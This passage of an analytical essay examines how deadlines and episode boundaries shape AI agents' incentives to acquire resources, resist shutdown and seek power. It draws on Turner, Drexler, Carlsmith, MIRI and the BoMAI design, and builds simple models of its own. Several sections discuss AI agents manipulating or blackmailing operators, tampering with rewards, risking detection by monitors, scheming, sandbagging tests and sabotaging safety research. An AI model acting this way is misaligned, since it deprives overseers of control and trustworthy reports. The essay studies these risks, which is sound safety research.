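With 51 steps or fewer, the agent can't flip bits fast enough to need more energy than the other region provides. It might still burn bits in h, since it doesn't care what happens there, but it gains nothing by doing so. From 52 steps to 101, each extra step requires two more bits from h. After that, the incentive stops growing because the agent has nothing left to flip.

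The deadline also limits how much damage the agent can do if it does care about h. Without a deadline, an agent that gives h some positive weight eventually burns nearly all of the bits there or sets them to 1. With a deadline of N steps, it can change at most 2N of them.

Some resources give an agent more effective actions within an episode, as a later deadline would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest modelling computing power with an agent whose actions have an effect only once every hundred turns unless it acquires a resource that lets it act more often. In an episode of 1,000 turns, the agent has 10 effective actions without the resource and could have hundreds with it.

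### Counting end states

The number of actions left before the end matters because possible outcomes multiply with each choice. One way to count them is to unroll the episode into a tree. The tree starts at the agent's first state and has a branch for each action, leading to a new state labelled with the step number and the route taken so far. Each new state branches in the same way until the episode ends. The tree has no loops, because a room the agent visits at step 3 and again at step 5 appears as two different states.

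The calculations that follow are an illustration, not a published theorem. Assume that the agent receives reward only at the end, and that each end state has an independent random reward from the same continuous distribution. Every end state is then equally likely to be the best, so the probability that a branch is optimal equals its share of the end states. If one branch offers b choices at each of k steps, it has bᵏ end states. The probability that it beats a dead end with a single end state is

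bᵏ / (bᵏ + 1)

For two choices per step, this is 2/3 with one step left and 0.999 with ten. We can model resources as raising the number of choices per step from two to three. In the last column of the table, the agent must also wait three steps, without any choice, before it gets the third option.

| Steps left | Two choices beat a dead end | Three choices beat two | Three choices after a three-step wait beat two |
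|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 60% | 33% |
| 5 | 97% | 88% | 22% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 98% | 68% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

If acquiring power takes no time, the branch with more choices is more likely to be the better one at every horizon, and its advantage grows as the horizon lengthens. If acquiring power takes time, the horizon must be at least about 2.7 times the wait for that branch to be favored, which means nine steps or more for a three-step wait. If two branches offer equal numbers of choices, each is better half the time, regardless of the episode's length.

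These percentages don't measure how much the agent gains. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n end states has an average reward of n/(n+1). With one step left, having three choices per step instead of two raises the average best reward by 0.083. With ten steps left, it raises it by less than 0.001, because both branches almost certainly contain a reward close to 1. The branch with three choices per step contains the highest reward 98% of the time, but a penalty of 0.01 for choosing that branch would outweigh its average gain.

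The result reverses if rewards have no upper limit. With an exponential distribution, where ever higher rewards are possible but increasingly rare, the gain grows from 0.33 times the average reward with one step left to about 4 times with ten steps left. Whether a longer episode makes acquisition worth giving up more for therefore depends on how much better the best outcomes are than good ones.

### More choices or more resources

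In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow studies finite decision trees without discounting. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with random desires. In a game called "Take or Wait?", Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. Gallow finds that she will probably wait, whether she commits to a complete plan at the start or works backwards from what she expects to choose later.

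If the game has n prizes whose values are independent and identically distributed, and Sia must take the last one if she reaches it, then the first prize is the best with probability 1/n. So Sia waits on the first day with probability 90% in a 10-day game and 97% in a 30-day game. When two prizes remain, she waits with probability 50%. The bias grows much more slowly than in the branching tree because each extra day adds only one end state.

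Gallow accepts that random desires favour actions that allow more choices later, but he denies that this amounts to a bias towards resources or survival. In one of his examples, an agent called Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More plans start with roulette than with the safe option, so, other things being equal, random desires favour risking death to have more choices later.

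A resource can be useful without adding any choices. Suppose an agent can move some quantity by 0.01 per step, and a new technology would let it move the quantity by 0.1. The number of actions is the same with or without the technology, so counting end states favors neither developing it nor skipping it. But an agent that wants to push the quantity as far as possible in one direction should develop the technology if it has enough time to use it. If development takes nine steps, it has enough time in any episode longer than ten steps. Counting end states doesn't capture this advantage because it treats their rewards as unrelated, while this agent's goal ranks them in order.

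### Results for a fixed horizon

Turner has informally applied his method of rearranging goals to agents with a fixed horizon. In his example, an agent sees a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips one particular pixel first, its later actions have no effect, which represents shutdown. If it flips a different pixel first, it can still produce 10¹⁹⁶ different sequences of images.

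For any goal that ranks whole sequences of images, at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 rearranged versions favour staying active, counting ties. In a ten-step episode, the same calculation gives 10³⁶ sequences. The minimum share rises with episode length, but at ten steps it is already so close to 1 that the increase makes no practical difference. Turner calls his claims corollaries of his general results and doesn't write out formal proofs.

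*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* lists four papers with power-seeking theorems, including one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which has no binding deadline, and one by Turner and colleagues, which uses discounting or averages over unlimited time. No published theorem seems to give the strength of the incentive to acquire power as a function of a fixed number of steps.

### The objection from constant branching

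In an online discussion, a critic pointed out to Turner that POWER depends on how a model represents its states. If every state in a tree leads to the same number of new states, and all rewards are independent with the same distribution, then every state has equal POWER because the tree looks the same from each one. The critic thought very detailed models of the world might often be like this. If a state includes the position of every atom, it may be possible to work out from it everything the agent has done so far, so no two routes lead to the same state.

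Adding a log of the agent's actions to any model also removes all differences in POWER, provided the number of available actions stays constant. The log doesn't change what the agent can do to the rest of the world, so the critic found it absurd that adding one could remove the case for instrumental convergence.

Turner agreed about POWER and accepted that most goals over the enlarged set of states favour no particular action. But he argued that these are not the same goals as before. The original goals ignore the log, so they give equal reward to states that differ only in their logs. If we carry those goals over, each action is optimal as often as before, and agents that tended to avoid shutdown still do. Giving every possible log an independent reward would introduce many goals that amount to wanting one arbitrary sequence of actions.

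Turner also objected that such a log would have to keep recording the agent's choices after the agent was destroyed. A security camera couldn't do that, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect what the camera records. The critic replied that the agent might survive inside a sealed box, where it could still choose actions that affect nothing outside. Turner wanted to weight goals by how likely real AI systems are to have them, with simpler goals counting for more. He also expected people to give agents structured goals, and he still expected instrumental convergence in practice for those goals.

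The dispute matters for the end-state count because the log can entirely remove the effect of the horizon. With two choices per step and ten steps left, the active branch has 1,024 end states and the dead end has one. If a log keeps recording two possible choices per step after shutdown, the dead end also has 1,024. If each of those end states has its own reward, staying active is optimal half the time, whatever the episode length. If the agent's goal doesn't depend on the log, the dead end counts as one outcome again, and staying active is again optimal 99.9% of the time.

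Many goals fall somewhere in between. For example, an agent might care how often it took each option but not in what order. Ten two-way choices then lead to 11 distinct outcomes instead of 1,024, so staying active beats a dead end 92% of the time. Ten three-way choices lead to 66 outcomes, so the three-way branch beats the two-way branch 86% of the time instead of 98%. The horizon still matters, but it matters less because the number of distinct outcomes grows more slowly.

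The shop's agent has an even simpler goal, since it compares end states only by the month's profit. Whether it will acquire more computing power depends on how much profit the extra power would add before the month ends, not on how many end states it would make possible.

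## The view that a deadline limits what is worth acquiring

The shop's agent should turn down any extra computing power that can't earn back its cost before the month ends. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that a deadline limits how much power an agent has reason to seek, and that a short deadline may leave it with almost no reason to seek any.

### Drexler's argument from bounded tasks

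*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the most detailed case for this view. Drexler expects very capable AI to be a large collection of services, such as translating a book or designing a machine part, which deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Many earlier writers had pictured it as a single agent with far-reaching goals.

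Drexler starts from the *orthogonality thesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Drexler points out that a very intelligent system can therefore have a very small goal. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and making the system more intelligent wouldn't widen that goal. He argues that for a task like this, long-term subgoals such as self-preservation or gathering resources bring no net benefit and waste resources.

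Drexler also expects development practices to limit acquisition. Abilities that a task doesn't need use computing power, so developers trying to reduce costs will remove them, much as race car designers leave out passenger seats. On this argument, stronger optimisation makes a system narrower rather than more dangerous.

Drexler says that optimisation tends to reduce risk when a task is limited in space, time and scope, and when the system's score includes a penalty for the resources it uses and for its side effects. A deadline meets only the condition on time. Drexler also reports a counterexample that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave in a conversation around 1990. An agent whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning all the resources it can reach into chess-playing machinery. The goal concerns a single game, but "best possible" puts no limit on how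 much effort is worthwhile.

One of Drexler's own examples of a dangerous system is an AI with internet access whose objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might crash a power grid to profit from a bet that prices will fall. The shop's agent is more like this system than like the translator, because it always gains from more profit.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists an adequate time horizon among the conditions for an AI system to seek power. The system has to care about consequences far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. For example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computing resources, even if they would help. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are too short to give even a very capable agent an incentive to acquire resources on a large scale, but helping a company grow over five years may be long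 enough. He sets no general threshold, because the time needed depends on how fast the agent can gain power and put it to use. The dangerous agents he has in mind optimise over more than about a month.

*Task AGI*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a related point about limited tasks. An AI that carries them out only has to be powerful enough to do so, whereas a "Sovereign" would presumably improve itself as much as it could. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky agrees that limited tasks may need only limited powers, but he warns that greater capability is useful in so many places that designers would presumably have to counteract the incentive to seek it everywhere it arises.

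None of these writers calculates how the incentive changes with the deadline. The models below show how it changes in simple cases, assuming an episodic agent that plans perfectly. They are illustrations, not published results.

### A detour of fixed length

Suppose an agent can start work at once on the only option available, or spend d steps without reward to open up n other options and then choose the best of them. Each option pays a fixed reward at every remaining step, and that reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

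The detour is optimal if the best of the n options, paid over T − d steps, brings more than the immediate option paid over T steps. If the best option pays M per step, the immediate option has to pay less than M × (1 − d/T), and the probability of that is M × (1 − d/T) itself. The best of n random rewards is n/(n+1) on average, so the detour is optimal with probability

n/(n+1) × (1 − d/T)

The table gives the results for three options and a four-step detour. The last column shows how much having the detour available adds to the agent's expected total reward.

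| Steps in the episode | Probability that the detour is optimal | Average gain from having the detour available |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.06 |
| 12 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 67.5% | 9.7 |
| 100 | 72% | 27.6 |

The probability that the detour is better cannot exceed 75%, because one time in four the immediate option is better than all three of the others. Most of the rise happens in the first 40 steps. The average gain keeps growing by about 0.3 per extra step, so lengthening the episode eventually stops changing how many goals make the detour worthwhile, but it continues to raise how much an agent with one of those goals could justify giving up to take it.

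With three options, the detour is more likely than not to be optimal only if the episode is more than three times as long as the detour. Even with unlimited options, the episode would have to be more than twice as long as the detour. When agents counted end states, extra choices became almost certain to be worth acquiring in a long episode because the choices multiplied at every step, but this detour opens its options only once.

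The probability depends on the ratio of the detour's length, d, to the episode's length, T. If a more capable agent can make the same detour in a tenth of the time, it has the same incentive in an episode a tenth as long. If developers keep a deadline fixed while their agents get faster, the deadline therefore limits those agents less.

### Resources that grow

Money and computing power differ from a one-off detour because an agent can use them to get more of them. Suppose an agent starts with one unit of resources and maximises its total output by the end of the episode. Each hour, it can use its resources to produce one unit of output per unit of resources, or it can reinvest them, in which case they grow at a rate g of 10% an hour but produce no output.

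With τ hours left, using a unit of resources for a moment yields output at a rate of 1. Reinvesting it adds new resources at a rate of g, and these can produce for the remaining τ hours. Reinvestment is therefore better as long as gτ is more than 1, which means that more than 1/g hours remain. At 10% an hour, that is 10 hours. An agent that grows for s hours and then produces until the end makes

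e^(gs) × (T − s)

and this total is highest at s = T − 1/g. If the episode is shorter than 10 hours, the agent should start producing at once and acquire nothing.

Suppose also that any attempt to grow carries a fixed chance that the operator will notice and shut the agent down, leaving it with no output. The agent should still take the risk if its expected output is higher than T, the output it could produce safely with its original unit. In the last column of the table, the agent also can't hold more than four units, perhaps because its cloud provider limits each customer.

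| Length of episode | Hours of growth | Peak resources | Total output | Highest risk worth taking | Highest risk worth taking with a ceiling of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 15 hours | 5 | 1.6 | 16.5 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 hours | 10 | 2.7 | 27.2 | 26% | 26% |
| 30 hours | 20 | 7.4 | 73.9 | 59% | 54% |
| 40 hours | 30 | 20.1 | 200.9 | 80% | 62% |

Without a ceiling, doubling the episode from 20 to 40 hours raises peak resources from 2.7 to 20 times the starting amount. The risk worth taking approaches 100% as the episode gets longer. In this model, a deadline strictly limits what is worth acquiring in short episodes but only weakly in long ones.

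A ceiling of four units has the most effect in long episodes. The agent reaches it after about 14 hours and has no reason to grow further, however late the deadline is. As the deadline moves later, the risk worth taking rises towards 75% but never passes it, because four units can produce at most four times as much as one. The average gain from acquisition still increases by three units of output for every extra hour.

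These results also depend on the chance of discovery being fixed. Suppose instead that the operator monitors the agent continuously and catches it at a rate of 5% for each hour it spends growing. This affects expected output as much as cutting the growth rate from 10% to 5%, so the agent needs 20 hours left instead of 10 for growth to be worthwhile. In a 40-hour episode, it should grow for 20 hours, even though it has a 63% chance of losing everything before it produces anything. If the operator catches it at a rate of 10% an hour or more, it has no incentive to grow, however long the episode is. A single check can't generally achieve this, because a long enough episode can make almost any one-off risk worthwhile.

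The rate of 10% an hour is a round number, not an estimate of how fast AI agents can acquire resources, and the results are sensitive to it. In a 40-hour episode, peak resources are 2.7 times the starting amount at 5% an hour, 20 times at 10% and 148 times at 15%. A small error in the growth rate can therefore lead an overseer who knows the deadline to badly misjudge how much the agent will acquire.

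*The advantage of not being open-ended*, an online essay, raises this problem for an AI that can spend resources on improving itself before it starts a task. It is hard to know beforehand how much time the AI will spend on self-improvement, because it can revise that decision along the way and may become too capable for its overseers to predict. The essay considers giving the AI 10 million processor cycles to improve itself and then a chess program, and requiring it to write a proposal for dividing them before it spends any. Overseers would then see the split in advance, but the total budget would not determine the amount of self-improvement, just as a 40-hour deadline does not determine the agent's peak resources.

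### Turnpike theory

Economists have studied a similar problem since the mid-twentieth century. Suppose a country wants to have certain stocks of steel, machines and grain in 50 years. It may do better to build up whatever mix grows fastest and switch later to the mix it wants than to work towards that mix from the start. *On two classical turnpike results for the Robinson–Solow–Srinivasan model* describes Paul Samuelson's original version of this problem, in which planners choose the best programme over a long but finite period, with given starting and final stocks.

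The answer is named after the turnpike, a type of fast road. As HET Website's *Optimal Growth* explains, a turnpike rarely starts or ends exactly where a driver does, but on a long journey it is best to join it early and leave it near the destination. In economics, the turnpike is a path of fastest balanced growth, along which all stocks expand in proportion. Keeler's *A Twisted Turnpike* (1970) summarises the basic result that long, efficient paths of accumulation stay near such a path most of the time. In 2023 Panek proved a particularly strong version for one family of models, in which an optimal economy that reaches the turnpike stays on it, except possibly in the last period.

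The growing agent follows the same pattern. It accumulates resources for most of a long episode and stops when 10 hours remain. Agents with 20-hour and 40-hour deadlines behave identically for the first 10 hours, so an overseer who watches only those hours can't tell which deadline an agent has. The overseer also can't tell what an agent wants to produce if the same resources are useful for all the possible products.

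The growing agent stops acquiring resources near the end, as the shop's agent did, because new ones no longer have time to make up for what it takes to acquire them. If an agent keeps acquiring resources in its last hours, they may make up for it unusually quickly, or the agent may value something after the deadline. The growing agent keeps what it has when it stops, however, so its accounts and servers may outlast the episode unless someone closes them.

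Samuelson's planners also had to finish with particular stocks, whereas the growing agent's leftover resources are worth nothing. If an agent's score counts what it holds at the end, its incentive to grow lasts longer. If each leftover unit counts as much as 4 hours of its output, the agent stops growing 6 hours before the end instead of 10. If each counts as much as 10 hours or more, the agent grows until the end. The shop's owner could create this incentive by scoring the agent on the value of the business at the end of the month instead of on the month's profit.

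A deadline may also be less sharp than the models assume. In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a reader argued that people will want AI systems to be flexible about time, and to consider whether they could get a much better coffee in five minutes and one second than in five minutes, or make much more money in 13 months than in a year.

Flexibility of this kind can weaken a deadline or remove its effect. Suppose the growing agent still gets credit for late output, but that output loses value at a rate of 20% an hour after the deadline. The agent then stops growing 5 hours before the deadline. If the rate is only 5% an hour, the agent gains more from growth than it loses from delay, so it always does better by waiting another hour before it starts to produce. A soft deadline limits acquisition only if late output loses value faster than the agent's resources can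 grow.

### Being shut down before the deadline

An agent with a deadline has no reason to care about surviving past it, but it can still lose from an early shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal takes any time to achieve, shutdown before the goal's horizon makes the agent less successful by definition. Unlike the incentive to acquire resources, the incentive to avoid shutdown doesn't depend on a long horizon. In the model above, an agent with a five-hour task has no reason to spend time growing, but it loses three hours of output if its operator switches it off after two.

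*The Veto Variable* accepts that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to make a prediction. The growth model gives the size for one case. At hour 30 of a 40-hour episode, an agent that never acquires anything would lose 10 units of output if it were shut down. An agent that has spent those 30 hours growing has produced nothing yet, so it would lose all 201 units. Its potential loss stays at 201 until it stops growing at hour 30, then falls to zero over the last 10 hours. A long deadline can therefore strengthen the incentive to avoid shutdown by making acquisition worthwhile.

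### A fixed target

So far the agent has always gained from producing more, but many tasks have a definite end, such as translating a book, fixing a bug or delivering 30 reports. Suppose the growing agent has to produce 30 units by the deadline and gets no extra reward for producing more or finishing early.

With 20 hours, the agent can't reach the target, because its highest possible output is 27.2. If it gets no credit for partial success, it has no reason to acquire anything. With 21 hours, it can barely succeed, and only by expanding its resources to at least 2.8 times the starting amount. With 25 hours, its original unit can produce only 25, so it still has to acquire resources, but growing them by 38% is enough. With 30 hours, the original unit can reach the target alone, so the agent doesn't need to acquire anything.

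For an agent with a fixed target, the incentive to acquire resources appears as the episode gets longer and later disappears. An operator who shortens the deadline from 30 hours to 25, hoping to make the agent less ambitious, gives it a new reason to acquire resources. The operator could remove that reason by providing more resources at the start, since an agent that begins with 1.2 units can produce 30 in 25 hours without acquiring more.

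This result holds only if the agent is indifferent to finishing early. Panek (2021) studied an economy that has to get from a fixed starting point to a target as quickly as possible. If the agent is rewarded for speed, it will triple its resources and finish in 21 hours, whether its deadline is 30 hours away or 300. Developers who reward speed, perhaps because computing time is expensive, can therefore restore the incentive to acquire resources that a generous deadline removed.

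### The cauldron and the probability of success

An agent in the real world can't be certain that it has reached its target, and extra resources could make it a little more certain. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment, have used this to argue that a limited goal doesn't necessarily lead to limited behaviour.

MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, illustrates the problem with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom carries on until it floods the workshop. Soares imagines that the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Although the goal looks limited because extra water adds nothing to the score, the broom maximises its expected score, which is the probability that the cauldron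 is full. If it is 99.9% sure and has spare resources, it will look for ways to use them to become surer, since the cauldron might have a leak, for example, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, adds a deadline to the example, so the broom has to make the cauldron at least 90% full before 1 pm. The broom can never be certain that it has succeeded, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. There can always be a more laborious plan with a slightly higher probability of success, so the broom prefers to work as hard as it can until 1 pm. The deadline limits when extra effort can help, but even combined with a cap on the score, it doesn't make the broom stop when a person would.

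This reply shows that the incentive remains, but not how strong it is. We can estimate its strength by assuming that the growing agent's output is normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to 10% of its mean. The agent still has to produce 30 units, and it now maximises its probability of doing so. The table gives the highest one-off risk of losing everything that this agent should accept in order to grow, alongside the corresponding risk for an agent that tries to produce as much as possible.

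| Length of episode | Probability of reaching the target without growth | Highest risk worth taking to reach the target | Highest risk worth taking to maximise output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | 2% | 98% | 44% |
| 30 hours | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| 35 hours | 92% | 8% | 71% |
| 40 hours | 99.4% | 0.6% | 80% |
| 50 hours | 99.997% | 0.003% | 91% |

MIRI's point holds in every row, since the agent always gains something from growth. Even the 30-hour deadline, which removed the incentive when output was certain, now leaves a large incentive. But as the deadline gets later, the risk worth taking falls quickly for the agent with a target and rises for the agent that maximises output. The two agents differ only in whether more output is always better.

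An agent that is already 99.4% sure of success can gain at most 0.6 percentage points, so even a small chance that acquisition will backfire should deter it. The argument for extreme behaviour is therefore strongest when acquisition is nearly risk-free. Carlsmith places one of Bostrom's best-known examples in this setting, in which an AI tasked with making a single paperclip takes over the world to be extra sure it has succeeded. That makes sense only if the AI is so powerful that a takeover is almost certain to work. A weaker AI would be more likely to succeed if it made the paperclip and stopped.

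Time constrains this agent less than it constrains one that maximises output, because once it has probably done enough, it loses very little by spending the remaining hours on something else. This is why Drexler's condition about costs matters. If the agent's score falls by 1% of the value of success whenever it acquires something, acquisition is no longer worthwhile under the generous 40-hour deadline, where it adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance of success. It is still worthwhile under the tighter 35-hour deadline, where it adds almost 8.

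Arbital proposes changing the rule by which the broom chooses a plan. A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold, such as 0.95, and doesn't look for a better one. In the example with uncertain output, ordinary work reaches that threshold once the deadline is about 36 hours away, and a satisficer then has no incentive to acquire anything.

An agent with a deadline has no incentive to avoid acquisition either. Arbital notes that flooding the workshop would also satisfy the broom's rule, and that the broom could destroy the world after 1 pm without breaking the rule. Ruling out such plans would take additional measures, such as penalties for effort or for large effects on the world.

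The rule also has to apply to every part of the system. Soares and Arbital both warn that an AI with a limited overall task might contain a subprocess that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible. The shop's agent could meet its sales target and stop looking for customers while such a subprocess continued to benefit from every extra server.

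## The view that the episode's boundary matters more than its length

In the deadline models, an agent can use whatever it acquires to earn more reward before the episode ends. If developers can prevent this, a longer episode no longer makes acquisition more worthwhile, because the agent would never recover what it gave up, however long it had. Some researchers therefore pay less attention to an episode's length than to what the agent can affect during it and whether the agent cares about anything afterwards.

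### Boxed Myopic AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed a design called Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI. They wanted an exception to the rule that a capable agent with almost any goal will seek power. They worried that an agent would take control of the process that gives it reward, and then defend that control against the people who could take it back.

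BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts m steps. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but the computer ends the episode before the door opens and enters a reward of 0 for every remaining step. While the door is shut, no information can leave the room.

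The argument that this agent has no use for outside power has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect anything outside until the operator leaves, and the episode is over by then.
3. The operator has already given all of that episode's rewards.
4. So nothing that BoMAI could change outside would increase the reward it is trying to maximise.

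The argument works for any episode length m. A bank account or a warehouse full of servers outside the room is worth nothing to the agent, whether the episode has ten steps or ten million.

### What the agent has to believe

The four steps describe how the room really works, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the room, which it has to learn. It considers a vast collection of *world-models*, programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards from the agent's actions, and gives more weight to those that predict well. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans with it. In some episodes, which become less frequent over time, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

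A model can predict every reward correctly and still be wrong about the outside world. Suppose one model treats the reward as the number that the operator types, and another treats it as the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well. But outside power is useful again to an agent that plans with the second model, because the agent might try to trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that overwrites the stored rewards.

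Carlsmith describes a similar problem in trained models. A model might care about its reward in a way that makes it want a certain number in a database never to be edited. It would then have an incentive to gain power and keep it indefinitely, however short its episode was. He therefore advises caution about changing the rewards of past episodes during training, because this could accidentally extend the episode.

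Cohen and colleagues try to steer BoMAI away from such models by penalising memory use. A model can use unlimited memory between episodes, but each unit it needs during an episode multiplies its starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, a model that needs five more units than another starts with 100,000 times less weight, other things being equal. If a model treats the outside world as frozen during the episode, all calculations about that world can wait until the door opens. A model in which rewards depend on what the operator does later has to compute this during the episode, when memory use is penalised.

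The paper calls a world-model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. The safety result relies on the *Space Requirements Assumption*, which states that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during episodes than the true model. Theorem 5 shows that, under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. After enough episodes, the agent's chosen model is accurate, and a small enough β makes it very likely that this model uses no more memory than the true one. By the assumption, such a model must be benign.

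The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes it takes for the agent to become safe. Before it does, the agent may plan with a model in which outside power is useful. A harsher penalty makes eventual safety more likely, but it also lowers the starting weight of the true model, which weakens the paper's limit on how often the agent will need its mentor.

Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period is not very dangerous. The mentor can show the agent that it gets no more reward once the door opens. They expect the agent to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. Nobody can test this by running BoMAI, because the algorithm has to simulate the entire world many times.

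Episode length can matter during this early period because BoMAI changes its world-model only between episodes. If it starts a month-long episode with a mistaken model, it acts on that model for a month.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence that larger environments take more memory to model. They used ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, from a public leaderboard. For each task, they picked the smallest neural network used by an agent that scored above the median. In tasks whose state consists of two to four numbers, the widest layer of that network had between 8 and 24 units. In the two tasks whose state consists of 24 numbers, it had 400 and 1,600 units.

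The trend fits the assumption but doesn't test it directly, because the assumption compares a model of the room with a model of the same room plus the outside world, while the trend comes from separate tasks. The fourfold difference in memory between two tasks of equal size also suggests that memory depends on more than size. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and propose comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

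### Power inside the room

The sealed room also contains the operator, who decides the reward. If the operator asks for the solution to a problem, BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing answer, which will be correct only insofar as the operator can tell right answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues regard this deception as a fault that people can fix by trial and error. Operators who discover that a solution was wrong can return with a better understanding of the problem and ask the agent for the best argument against the next proposal.

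They consider blackmail more serious. The agent could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless it gets a high reward, and since it doesn't care about that world, it has no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They answer that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. But an operator who does nothing also can't use the agent's work. For example, a cancer treatment the agent proposes is useful only if someone tries it.

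An example shows how influence over the operator can depend on m. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 points per step. The agent can instead spend 20 steps winning the operator over, earning nothing, and then get the maximum of 1 point per step. If the operator notices during those 20 steps and opens the door, the agent is left with nothing. The last column of the table gives the highest risk of this that the agent should accept.

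| Steps in the episode | Reward from honest work | Reward after winning the operator over | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 30 | none |
| 100 | 80 | 80 | none |
| 200 | 160 | 180 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 980 | 18% |

Manipulation is worthwhile only in episodes of more than 100 steps. The risk worth taking stays below 20% no matter how long the episode is, because the operator can't give more than 1 point per step. The incentive therefore grows with length up to a limit, as it did for the growing agent whose resources were capped.

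An agent also loses more from an early exit when the episode is longer. If the operator opens the door with 40 steps left, an agent doing honest work loses 32 points, compared with 792 points if 990 steps are left. The agent therefore has more reason to keep the operator in the room when the episode is long.

### Opening the door

A month-long episode in this room would require the operator to stay there for a month. The design is better suited to written work that a person can judge on the spot, such as an argument or a research proposal. The shop's agent needs the internet to reach customers and money to buy stock, and its profit depends on how customers and suppliers respond. Many other jobs also take a month because they involve a lot of waiting for other people, and their results depend on what those people do.

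This kind of work requires the agent's actions to affect the outside world, and the outside world to affect the agent's reward, before the episode ends. The sealed room is designed to prevent this. Once the door is open, the agent can earn reward from a customer's payment, but also from a hijacked account. Outside power can then be useful to the agent, and its value again depends on how much reward it can produce in the time left.

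Cohen and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a variant of their design in which two AI systems debate a yes-or-no question in front of a human judge. Without a sealed room, each system would have an incentive to gain power and settle the debate in its own favour.

Developers could keep the door shut and divide the month into short episodes. Each day, the agent would suggest what the shop should do next, and the operator would score the suggestions and leave. People would then carry out the ones they approved, and the next episode could begin with the results. The agent would have no incentive to acquire anything outside. But it would be rewarded only for suggestions that looked good to the operator that day, not for the month's profit.

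Another of Cohen and colleagues' variants makes some use of later results. At the end of each episode, the operator estimates the probability of some future event. The agent aims to have the operator give a high probability to events that happen and a low one to events that don't. It learns what tends to happen from a log of past events, but it predicts future entries as if its own actions had no effect on them, so it sees no benefit in rigging the outcome. This variant also needs the room, because without it the agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something better at making predictions.

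### Month-long episodes outside the room

Carlsmith considers an agent that is trained on episodes lasting a calendar month and seeks as much reward as it can get within each episode. This agent has an incentive to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt would increase its reward before the month ends.

How much this matters depends on how long a takeover attempt would take. In one of Carlsmith's examples, no takeover is possible for at least six months. An agent with a shorter episode has no reason to help with one, and if it can earn reward by reporting that other AI systems are planning a takeover, it has an incentive to do so. An agent with a year-long episode might do better by joining them. The time needed would shrink as AI systems became more capable, so an episode length that rules out takeover for one generation of agents may not rule it out for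 the next.

A long episode can also give an agent reason to hide its aims. Carlsmith uses the word *schemer* for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. An agent that cares only about the current episode can behave much like a schemer if its developers would shut it down or modify it mid-episode if they discovered its aims. He thinks that in a long episode, this behavior could closely resemble a schemer's long-term planning.

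Carlsmith expects that developers can expose an agent that only wants reward within the episode by offering it reward for behaving badly. A schemer might refuse the offer because it expects to gain more by keeping its aims hidden. But a reward-seeking agent in a long episode may have the same reason to refuse. Suppose developers offer it 5 points for bad behaviour on day 3 of a month-long episode, and it expects them to shut it down if it accepts. It should refuse if it expects to earn more than 5 points over the rest of the month.

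Tests of ability have a similar problem. Carlsmith argues that an agent seeking reward within the episode wouldn't deliberately underperform on a task that developers can check if the episode contains only that task. If the test is part of a month-long job, the agent might do badly on purpose to avoid restrictions that would reduce its later reward. Developers can avoid both problems by running each test as its own episode, as long as the agent doesn't care about other episodes.

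Carlsmith also points out that a month is very different from a trillion years. Even an agent with a month-long episode has no reason to plant security flaws in its developer's code for an escape next year, or to sabotage safety research so that a takeover can succeed in ten years. Schemers might do both. Carlsmith is especially worried about such early sabotage because it is meant to help AI systems take over, not just to make their work look good to overseers.

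### Do long episodes create longer-term goals?

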